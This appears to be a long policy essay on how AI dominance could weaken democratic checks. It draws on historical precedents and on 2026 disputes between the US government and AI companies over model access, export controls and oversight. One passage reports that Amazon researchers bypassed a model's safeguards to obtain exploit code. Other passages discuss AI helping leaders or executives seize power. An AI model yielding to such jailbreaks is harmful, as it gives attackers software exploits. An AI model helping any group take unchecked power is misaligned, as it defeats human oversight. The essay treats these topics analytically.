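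The theory has exceptions. Russia and China fought huge wars with huge armies and didn't become democracies, which Brooks attributes to coercion and propaganda. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth limit their claim to a "Goldilocks zone" of countries that already had capable governments and fought wars that were terrible but survivable. This limit makes the theory more accurate but leaves fewer cases to test it on.

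The book concludes that war "has stopped functioning as a democratizing force", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Forged Through Fire* (2017). In NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*, Ferejohn blames this on professional armies, the end of conscription and the automation of warfare, and asks whether ordinary citizens will be needed only as "consumers and voters".

These theories are compatible because Schlesinger's is about how power is divided between the president, Congress and the courts, while Ferejohn and Rosenbluth's is about how much rulers concede to everyone else. A long war can both strengthen the president and win new rights for soldiers. The worst combination would be leaders who still felt threatened but no longer needed many people to defend the country. AI dominance could produce this if leaders spent decades worrying about a rival's secret project and machines did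 the soldiers' work.

### Why the United States did not become a garrison state

Lasswell named the United States as one of the countries where a garrison state might appear. Aaron Friedberg, in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), asks why one didn't. He studied how the government raised money and troops, made weapons, funded military research and supported defence industries between 1945 and about 1961. In each area, influential people proposed policies that would have required a much stronger central state, and they lost. Truman repeatedly asked Congress for universal military training, for example, but Congress never agreed to it.

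Friedberg gives two main reasons for this restraint. The separation of powers gave opponents many chances to block a proposal, and Americans, including many of their leaders, disliked strong central government. He admits that some people had bad motives, since many southern Democrats who wanted a weak federal government were racists. He also thinks the restraint helped the United States win the Cold War, because it kept the economy healthy and made a long contest easier for voters to accept.

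The political scientist Stephen Krasner suggested a competing explanation, that nuclear weapons let a weak government have the world's most formidable military. Friedberg replies that the Soviet Union had the same weapons and mobilised its society far more, so the weapons can't have determined the American choice. He is right, but nuclear weapons may still have made it possible to defend the country with less mobilisation. If the United States had needed to match the Soviet army man for man, the opponents of a strong state might have lost.

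Some historians think Friedberg is too positive. The Claremont Review of Books contrasts him with Michael Hogan, whose *A Cross of Iron* is much more critical of the national security state, though even Hogan accepts that the outcome could have been worse.

Friedberg's explanation is only moderately reassuring about AI. Opponents of the garrison state could appeal to people who didn't want to pay higher taxes or send their sons to training camps. An AI programme needs no draft, and it might not need higher taxes either, since private investors have paid for most of the data centres. People who dislike big government might then have much less to object to, at least until the government used the systems on its own citizens.

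In older American debates over joining wars in Europe and Asia, both sides also warned of a garrison state. According to The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State*, opponents said that joining would militarise the country, and supporters said that staying out would. Woodrow Wilson argued that without the League of Nations the country would have to stay armed for an endless series of wars. Someone could similarly argue that AI dominance would end the emergency for good, but that depends on whether a dominant state ever feels safe enough to relax.

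### Rome after Carthage

Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC and then had no equal in the Mediterranean. Within a century its republic was collapsing. A crowd led by senators killed the reformer Tiberius Gracchus in 133 BC, the general Sulla marched his army on Rome in 88, Julius Caesar did the same in 49, and by 27 Caesar's heir Augustus ruled alone.

The Roman historian Sallust, in *The War with Jugurtha*, blamed Rome's political decline on the loss of its enemy, Carthage. He wrote that before Carthage fell, fear had preserved good morals, and the Senate and people had governed together with moderation. Peace and prosperity then made the nobles greedy and the people unruly, and a few men ended up with the treasury, the provinces and the glory.

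Sallust makes early Rome sound far more harmonious than it was, since its commoners spent about two centuries fighting the aristocracy for political rights. Fear of foreigners also returned later without restoring unity. In 105 BC Germanic tribes destroyed a large Roman army at Arausio, in what is now southern France. Voters responded by electing the general Gaius Marius consul five years in a row, although Roman law barred repeated terms. This seems to fit Schlesinger's theory, in which an emergency helps one leader, better than it fits Sallust's.

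Many books say that Marius created a professional army in 107 BC by accepting volunteers who owned no property, and that these soldiers became loyal to their general because they relied on him for land. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), by the historian Bret Devereaux, explains that specialists no longer believe in a single "Marian reform". Ancient authors liked to credit big changes to one great man. Marius did take volunteers, but Scipio Aemilianus had already recruited about 4,000 volunteers in 134 BC, after the Senate refused to let him raise fresh troops.

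Soldiers did come to depend on their generals, but probably later. The encyclopaedia entry *Marian reforms* attributes this dependence to the civil wars, in which each army believed it was defending the republic and generals raised pay to keep their men loyal. Sulla's march on Rome shows that the soldiers could matter more than the officers. A popular assembly had transferred his command in a lucrative eastern war to Marius, and his men feared that other troops would get the plunder. According to the ancient historian Appian, all but one of Sulla's senior officers refused to march on the city, but the soldiers went anyway.

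Dominance contributed to this mainly by making office more valuable, until, in Przeworski's terms, it was worth more than the penalty for keeping it by force. Ancient Roman History 31-14, a teaching site, lists wealth from conquest and long campaigns among the causes of the republic's fall, along with violent competition within the aristocracy and the aristocracy's relations with the people. A command abroad could make a man rich enough, and popular enough with his troops, to defy the Senate.

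Rome only partly fits the argument in *Forged Through Fire* that people gain rights when the state needs them as soldiers. This happened most clearly when Rome's Italian allies revolted in 91 BC and obtained citizenship. But Rome needed soldiers as much as ever when the republic fell, and the soldiers used their leverage to get money and land from whichever general they served. People with bargaining power don't necessarily use it to defend elections.

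### Britain widens the vote

Britain came out of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 with by far the strongest navy, and it was soon the leading industrial power. Over the next seventy years it became much more democratic. Before the Reform Act of 1832 about one man in eight could vote. The act raised this to about one in six, a second act in 1867 to one in three, and a third in 1884 to more than half.

So dominance doesn't have to weaken institutions at home, though there is little sign that it strengthened them. The need for soldiers doesn't explain these acts well, because Britain had a small volunteer army. Domestic unrest better explains at least the first two. *Views from the Sovereign Bond Market* uses the yield on British government bonds to measure how worried investors were about politics. Yields rose sharply around the acts of 1832 and 1867 and then returned to their earlier level, but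 did not jump in 1884. Investors had money at stake, so their fears are probably better evidence than speeches by politicians who wanted to frighten Parliament into reform.

Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023) explain the 1832 act as part of building a stronger state. Country landowners had opposed professional police forces since the revolution of 1688, because they thought the police would give the Crown too much power. Once Parliament had reformed budgets and elections, taxpayers could trust their representatives to control the money, and through it the police. This is encouraging for anyone worried about new tools of force, but it depended on taxpayers getting control over the budget before they accepted the police.

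There are less flattering explanations for the Second Reform Act of 1867. Lord Derby's Conservative minority government passed it partly to outdo the Liberals. Carlisle, in *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*, reports that older historians concentrated on parliamentary manoeuvres, that newer ones look more at class relations, and that people still commonly call the act's passage an "accident".

Safety from foreign attack may have helped reform indirectly. In the 1790s, when Britain was at war with revolutionary France, the government put reformers on trial for treason. It would have been harder to call reformers traitors in 1867, when Britain faced no imminent invasion. This explanation is plausible, but Britain was also much more industrial and more literate by 1867, so peace was only one of many differences.

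Democracy at home could also encourage empire abroad. *Democratic Militarism* links the wider suffrage to Britain's growing obsession with defending India, even as India became a strategic liability. In its theory, poorer voters are more willing to support defence because they pay a smaller share of the cost. The roughly 250 million Indians under British rule by the 1880s had no say in this, which shows that a leading power can become more democratic at home while ruling other people without their consent.

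### The nuclear monopoly

A closer precedent for AI is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) restates the argument of *The Manhattan Trap* and starts from these four years. But the monopoly fell well short of dominance, because the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe.

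The first dispute was over who would control the technology. In October 1945 Truman endorsed the May-Johnson bill, which War Department advisers had helped to draft. It would have created a commission whose two most powerful officials could be military officers, and imposed large fines and prison terms on anyone who shared atomic information. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the bill's House sponsor, Andrew May, allowed a single day of hearings. Scientists who had built the bomb went to Washington to object, founded a federation with one small office and one secretary, and won support from groups including the League of Women Voters and the Farm Bureau. May allowed a second day of hearings, Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support.

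Congress instead passed a bill by Senator Brien McMahon, which Truman signed in August 1946. It gave five civilian commissioners control of the programme and custody of the weapons. The country's checks on power had worked in under a year, despite opposition from the army and, at first, the president.

The same law was much less liberal about information. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that late changes added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets. The law defined "Restricted Data" so broadly that it could be read as making new weapons information "born secret", even if a scientist had worked it out without government help, according to a Physics World review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's work. The public could see little of what the civilians now in control were doing.

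Presidential control of the bomb developed separately, and Congress never voted on it. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the head of the Manhattan Project reported that another bomb could be ready in about a week. The army's chief of staff replied that nobody could drop it without the president's express authority. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from President and the Bomb, traces the rule to this exchange. Truman told his cabinet on 10 August that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

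In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to give the armed forces custody of all US atomic bombs. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) quotes Truman's reply that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it kills women and children. Truman refused the request two days later. In September a secret policy paper, NSC-30, formally left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president. The White House said in 1950 that "by law" only the president could authorise their use, but no statute covered the question.

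Truman took this power because he didn't want anyone to use the bomb and trusted himself more than the generals. His successors inherited it whether or not they shared his reluctance. Eisenhower moved most of the weapons into military custody and approved their use in advance in some circumstances, but the authority still came from the president. Anyone who thinks a well-meaning leader should take personal charge of a dangerous AI system, to keep it out of worse hands, should probably also consider the later leaders who would inherit that control.

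Wills (2010), in *Bomb Power*, traces the national security state to the Manhattan Project and its secrecy. But the weapon itself and the fear of a rival probably explain that state better than dominance does. Presidential control outlasted the American nuclear monopoly and became more important once Soviet missiles could arrive within half an hour.

Ordinary politics remained competitive, and the bomb gave Truman no advantage in it. Voters gave Congress to the Republicans in 1946, and in 1947 Congress approved a constitutional amendment limiting future presidents to two elected terms. Truman was so unpopular that most pollsters expected him to lose the 1948 election, but he won by 303 electoral votes to 189, and his party took back both houses.

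The government also still needed soldiers. In 1948 the labour leader A. Philip Randolph warned that Black men would refuse to serve in a segregated army. Truman ordered equal treatment in the armed forces on 26 July, three days after rejecting Forrestal's request. He also wanted Black votes that autumn, so the order doesn't prove that the threat worked. But it is the kind of bargain that Ferejohn and Rosenbluth describe, and the atomic bomb hadn't made such bargains unnecessary.

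### After the Soviet Union

When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the United States had no equal rival for the first time since the Second World War. Schlesinger's theory predicts that Congress would recover some of its power, and in several ways it did. Republicans won both houses in 1994 and impeached President Clinton in 1998. The armed forces shrank from about two million people to 1.4 million by 2000.

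Some secrecy also ended. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which grew out of the scientists' campaign of 1945, recalls that Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a full list of nuclear tests and the size of the country's plutonium and enriched uranium stocks. One newspaper columnist compared the first release to Pearl Harbor. The effect was limited because O'Leary's successors mostly returned to secrecy, though nobody could make the published facts secret again.

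Presidents could still fight without much help from Congress or the public. In 1999 Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over Kosovo. A resolution to authorise the air war failed in the House in a 213–213 tie, but the bombing continued. Congress funded the war, but no Americans died in combat and few voters had to give anything up. This supports Ferejohn's worry more than Schlesinger's, because the president acted even though the sense of danger was low.

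The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the best American test, because they made Americans more afraid while leaving the country just as dominant. Three days later Congress authorised force against those responsible, with one vote against, and later presidents used that authority against groups that didn't exist in 2001. President George W. Bush secretly let the National Security Agency bypass the 1978 surveillance law, and the public learned of it only four years later. Presidential power therefore grew quickly when Americans felt threatened, even though no other state could match their country. Checks on that power worked slowly. The Supreme Court rejected Bush's military tribunals in 2006, and voters gave the Democrats Congress that year and the presidency in 2008.

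The timing of American polarization doesn't fit well with a popular version of Sallust's theory, in which Americans turned on each other because they had lost a common enemy. The parties in Congress had been moving apart since the 1970s, before the Soviet Union collapsed, largely because conservative southerners left the Democrats after the civil rights laws. China's rise has since given Americans a strong rival again, but it hasn't brought them together. The largest fall V-Dem has recorded in American liberal democracy came in 2025, when the country was less dominant than in 1995.

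### Every one of them needed people

The historical evidence better supports the idea that fear strengthens executives than the idea that dominance alone ruins institutions. But these dominant states depended on many people. Augustus needed more than 25 legions to hold his empire. Victorian Britain needed sailors, miners and mill workers, and it widened the vote when enough of them became hard to ignore. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The scientists who defeated the May-Johnson bill had a good argument, but they also had skills the government wanted for its next weapons, and many of them were ready to return to their universities.

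Even the rulers of Lasswell's garrison state needed their people's willing cooperation. They had to keep up morale because, as he noted, workers could easily sabotage an assembly line. They had to even out incomes somewhat so that people would be willing to fight, and they needed many scientists and engineers, whose habit of testing things for themselves would make the state less rigid. He expected unskilled workers to be treated worst, because machines were making them less valuable in factories and therefore in war. If AI did the same to skilled workers, soldiers and scientists, a government could have the garrison state's powers without needing its people's cooperation. Rome, Britain and the United States were never in that position, so their history can't show how such a state would behave.

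## Who controls frontier AI inside the United States in 2026?

Private companies still own and run the best American AI models, but during 2026 the president's officials gained considerable influence over who could use them and when. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government hasn't published its rules, so outsiders don't know which models the rules cover, who has seen the rules, or whether a company may still share a model with a foreign government. Officials describe their actions as sensible precautions with software that can break into computer networks. The United States doesn't dominate AI yet, but the events of 2026 are the best evidence so far on whether a president or a company could capture American AI, and on which checks would take effect.

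### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's contracts for national security work banned the use of its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. Amodei said at the time that Hegseth had threatened both to label the company a security risk and to use the Defense Production Act to compel its cooperation, implying that Claude was both dangerous and indispensable. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes most of this chronology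 from the appeals court's opinion.

The department had a reasonable case for refusing Anthropic's terms. Nobody elected Amodei, and a general wouldn't want a contractor to decide during a war whether a lawful operation could continue. But an "any lawful use" clause leaves the law as the only limit, and Amodei thinks existing law would allow a lot of domestic surveillance. Hegseth could also have bought from another company, as he did when OpenAI signed a contract for classified work. The risk label went further than switching suppliers, because it also covered contractors who used Claude in the department's systems.

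Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. It won a ruling in the federal district court for Northern California. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against it two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Congress had passed that law mainly with foreign suppliers in mind, such as the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Trump appointed both Katsas and Neomi Rao, who joined him. Karen Henderson, whom George H. W. Bush appointed, dissented.

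The tech trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

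By 20 November, the court had not announced whether it would take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. So Anthropic may still win, but the department's 180 days ran out on 2 September, three weeks before the appeals court ruled.

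### A voluntary framework

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* traces Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, to that announcement. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and they can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence and no right to enforce it in court.

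An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. In NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, he also says the order covers only models with a big jump in hacking ability, like Mythos, and not routine upgrades.

The companies were pleased with the order. Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right". Lawfare asked why they would welcome an order that couldn't compel them to do anything, and suggested that one reason was that nobody had written the framework's terms yet.

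Legal commentators disagreed about whether the order was too weak or too strong. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it had the basic structure of a workable system but should have been mandatory. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout praised the voluntary approach but warned that classified tests could turn it into "a de facto gatekeeping regime" and give later administrations too much leverage over developers. An article in Just Security expressed less concern, arguing that only Congress could create a licensing requirement and that the courts would quickly stop a president who tried to impose one alone.

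### Export controls on two models

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June the government sent Anthropic a letter that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the Commerce Department could restrict foreign users in California as well as in France. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of export controls for such a purpose.

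Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the letter didn't explain the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The concern came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

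Anthropic argued that this was not unusual. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Those models included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so the controls were withholding a capability that foreigners could already get elsewhere. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the government has published nothing to compare with its results.

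The government had grounds for caution. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks most of a model's blocked abilities. It also considers Mythos 5 better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. An official who learned of a hole in the safeguards three days after the launch might reasonably have stopped access before studying the report.

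Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. But DW reports that Lutnick also listed commitments from Anthropic in a letter.

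Anthropic publicly committed to giving officials earlier access to its most capable models, telling them quickly about serious jailbreaks, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and working towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. Early access was a smaller concession than it sounds, because Anthropic had already let the government test models for nearly two years. But the president's order of 2 June had left early access voluntary, and four weeks later Anthropic had promised more of it while regaining permission to sell its best product.

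*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy publication *Transformer*, argues that officials probably weren't very frightened of Fable 5 and were punishing a company that had defied the Pentagon. Officials were hostile to the company, but the controls lasted only 18 days, and what happened next suggests that the government wanted a say over other companies too.

### OpenAI's limited release

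On 24 June, as OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, Altman talked to Lutnick about the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it would at first give the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the group at around 20 and added that OpenAI hadn't expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI complied but wrote that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

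On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general release. The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats that clearance as the point when government approval became normal practice. Conner, who works for this left-leaning think tank, also wrote the Lawfare article, so the two count as one opinion. But people with other politics had reached the same view in June. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the voluntary programme an involuntary approval system. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) treated OpenAI's case as settling whether the government was singling out Anthropic.

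OpenAI's case makes simple retaliation a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the government treated the two companies alike. Anthropic received a binding order after releasing its model, while OpenAI received a request before releasing its own. OpenAI also had a strong reason to agree to the request, because it had just watched Commerce take a competitor's best model off the market.

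The president's officials gained influence over who gets a model first, but nobody in the government took either company's weights or made a model loyal to the president. This influence is a milder form of the exclusive access that worries Forethought. Thirty days is a short head start now, but it would matter much more once AI greatly sped up AI research. Conner imagines the government secretly accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the current rules wouldn't require anyone to tell the public if it did.

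### An unpublished framework and a public accord

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework and declined to release it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under freedom of information law, then sued for them (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported in November 2026 that officials were still refusing ("Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework").

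Some secrecy is justified, because a published hacking test would help developers train their models to pass it. But the president's order only calls the testing process classified. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long they have and how a company can appeal.

The president's next agreement with the industry was much more public. On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord leaves open the possibility of making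 these steps law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and planned to name about ten people to monitor it and, after consulting the industry, someone to oversee it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the deal as telling companies to press ahead and "police yourselves".

An outside audit could be very useful, depending on what the auditor may see and who reads the report. Under this accord, the reports go to the company's directors, who can dismiss an executive but also benefit from a fast release. The accord would do little about a secret plan that an executive and the board shared, and it puts no limits on the president.

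Trump also told government agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This is a bad term for AI in general, because AI includes simple programs, such as one that sorts an agency's mail. If officials use the same term for simple programs and superintelligent ones, Congress and the public will find it harder to tell when the government has bought something that could change who holds power. Statutes still refer to artificial intelligence, so the instruction doesn't change any company's legal duties.

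### What the courts, Congress and the states did

The article in Just Security was right that a president needs a statute to license AI models, but the courts had little chance to enforce this. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law that exempts most decisions under it from the usual rules for challenging an agency. Anthropic could still have raised constitutional objections, but it complied and negotiated, and Commerce withdrew the controls before any judge ruled on them. OpenAI had even less to challenge, because the government had only made a request. Companies also have good reason to settle if they will need officials' goodwill for their next release.

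Courts were more useful in the Pentagon dispute, where Anthropic had a formal decision to contest and had already lost the Pentagon as a customer, though one court helped the company and another did not. Protect Democracy's lawsuit gives the public a separate legal route that doesn't depend on a company being willing to antagonize the government.

Congress did very little while Republicans controlled it. Several senators wrote to ask about the framework, and members introduced bills, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which Conner calls early attempts to deal with the problem. He would like Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to public disclosure, review by a judge and possibly a congressional override. House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the White House meeting on 29 September, where the president and the companies settled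 on voluntary steps.

The midterm elections change Congress's ability to investigate more than its ability to legislate. From January, Democrats will chair every committee and can subpoena the framework, Lutnick's letters and the messages between officials and companies. Members of the intelligence committees can also ask to see the classified test. The majority can refuse to fund a programme until officials answer its questions, or attach conditions to the annual defence bill, which presidents seldom want to veto.

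Democrats can't pass a law on their own. They are some 35 House seats short of overriding a veto, and they can't end a Senate filibuster without Republican help. Subpoenas can also be slow. In April 2019 a Democratic House subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, who testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office. A similar delay now would last until early 2029, when the next president takes over. AI companies would probably produce documents faster than the White House, since they have weaker grounds for withholding them from Congress, and their copies might be enough to show what officials asked for.

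The midterms may also affect how officials behave before anyone issues a subpoena. Officials who expect to explain a decision under oath have more reason to write down the grounds for it, but they might also make more requests by telephone to avoid leaving a written record.

California and New York have passed laws that apply to frontier AI projects. California's law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, and New York's is similar. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a multi-year ban on state AI regulation. Trump tried to discourage state regulation with an executive order that December. Morrison Foerster (2025) describes the order as a revised version of a draft that many members of Congress, including some Republicans, had opposed. An executive order can't repeal state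 laws, but the Justice Department can challenge them in court.

State laws would help outsiders notice if a company was capturing AI, because a worried engineer would have someone to tell and some protection from dismissal. These laws are much weaker against a president, since California can't order the NSA to publish a test or the Commerce Department to withdraw an export control. States can also become dependent on the companies they regulate. According to a Fox Business headline, the office of California's governor has promoted a 50% discount on Claude for state and local agencies.

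### What companies got for their money

AI companies and their executives spent heavily on politics before the midterms. Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates who favour light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI rules.

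These donations don't explain the government's decisions well. Hegseth changed the Pentagon's contract terms in January, before Anthropic's gift, and the government restricted OpenAI's release despite Brockman's money. Companies seem to have had more success in shaping the terms of policy than in influencing particular decisions. The government cut its review period from 90 days to 30 after the industry and its allies objected, and companies were already taking some of the steps requested in the September accord. Election spending may matter more in 2027, when a divided government has to bargain over a federal AI law.

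Anthropic also tried to influence that law directly. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it could show a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and federal law would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws wasn't precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

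The court requirement is weak protection against dangerous AI, because officials may not be able to prove that a catastrophe is imminent before it happens, but it is much stronger protection against a president than anything in force now. Under such a law, the government would have needed a judge's approval for the June controls, and a single verbal report would probably not have been enough to get it. The same clause would make it harder for the government to stop a company that was building something dangerous, including AI that could help its executives take power. When a company writes a law that limits the government's power over it, the company deserves suspicion even if its argument is good.

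So far no company looks close to capturing the government. Anthropic lost its best product for nearly three weeks because of one letter, and OpenAI held back a flagship model because officials asked. Both cases support nonplus's view that a government can restrain a company it is watching. But both companies were selling their models openly, and officials would have had less warning about a system that a company used only internally, which is the case Cotra worries about.

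### Security oversight or executive discretion

There is a good case that the government's actions in 2026 were mostly lawful, if clumsy, security oversight. Mythos had real and unusual abilities. The government had to act on them without a law designed for the purpose, so it used its existing powers over exports and military purchasing. It restored Anthropic's models once the company had fixed the reported problem, and it cleared GPT-5.6 in under two weeks. It restricted both a company it was feuding with and one whose president was a major Trump donor. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision. A White House spokeswoman quoted by IAPP called the June order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security.

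The evidence that control is discretionary lies mainly in how officials made their decisions. They gave Anthropic no specific written reasons on 12 June, and they kept the framework secret. They also switched between an export letter, a private request and a procurement label. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser whom PYMNTS quotes from Politico, called this an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. Officials with this much freedom can favour one company over another without leaving a written record, and companies will try to please them unasked.

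Both accounts can be true. The danger may be real and the officials sincere, and the president may still gain a power that Congress never voted to create. Truman's control of the atomic bomb began in a similar way. In the long run, intentions matter less than whether anyone can review officials' use of the power and revoke it.

The most useful evidence for distinguishing honest oversight from favouritism would be the NSA's scores for each model and what officials then did. If officials applied one threshold to everyone, models with similar scores should get similar treatment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two such models have a 90% chance of equal treatment under honest oversight and a 50% chance if officials favour their friends. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would put the probability of honest oversight at 64% after seeing equal treatment, or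 17% after seeing unequal treatment. One case of unequal treatment would therefore be much more informative than one case of equal treatment.

Requiring a company to fix a hacking loophole before it releases a model fits a security purpose. But Conner thinks it is easy to imagine officials secretly making demands that don't, such as that a model describe the president or an election differently. Congress could look for such demands in the companies' records next year.

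A company could also test whether the framework is voluntary by declining to join and releasing a covered model anyway, though no company has an obvious incentive to try. The framework would be voluntary if officials responded only with evidence about that model's risks, but not if they sent an export letter that gave no reasons or cancelled an unrelated contract.

Two further tests are likely. The D.C. Circuit may rule for Anthropic, which would require the department to restore a supplier its secretary had denounced or find another way to exclude it. In January 2029 a new president will inherit the framework, the NSA's list of covered models and the precedent of 12 June. A successor from either party could publish the rules or ask Congress to replace them, but might also prefer to keep having companies ask permission.

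## Can safeguards be fixed in place before the advantage arrives?

A new president would not need Congress to change many of the rules that now limit the government's use of AI. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time. No specific rules cover the armed forces' use of general-purpose models. Anyone who wants more durable safeguards probably has to get them while leaders still need votes in Congress, engineers' work and officers' cooperation.

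| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | A leader no longer needs people who might refuse | Whoever can retrain or replace the model |
| Divided command over military AI | One person directs enough machines to seize the capital | The president alone, unless the rule is a statute |
| Oversight between branches | Officials misuse AI in secret | Officials who withhold records, or a Congress that stops asking for them |
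| Several projects, or one shared with allies | One company or office has AI that nobody can match | A government that merges the projects, or a project that pulls far ahead |

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed law-following AI in a 2025 article for the *Fordham Law Review*. They want AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, to serve their principals only within the law, and to refuse actions that would violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. An accountant who commits fraud on a client's instructions is still guilty of fraud, so a client who wants to commit fraud has to find an accountant willing to take that risk, which wouldn't be necessary with an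 obedient AI.

Punishing the person who gave an illegal order is a poor safeguard when that person is the president. Presidents can pardon people who commit federal crimes for them, and in 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. After a successful coup, there might be no one left with the power to prosecute the president.

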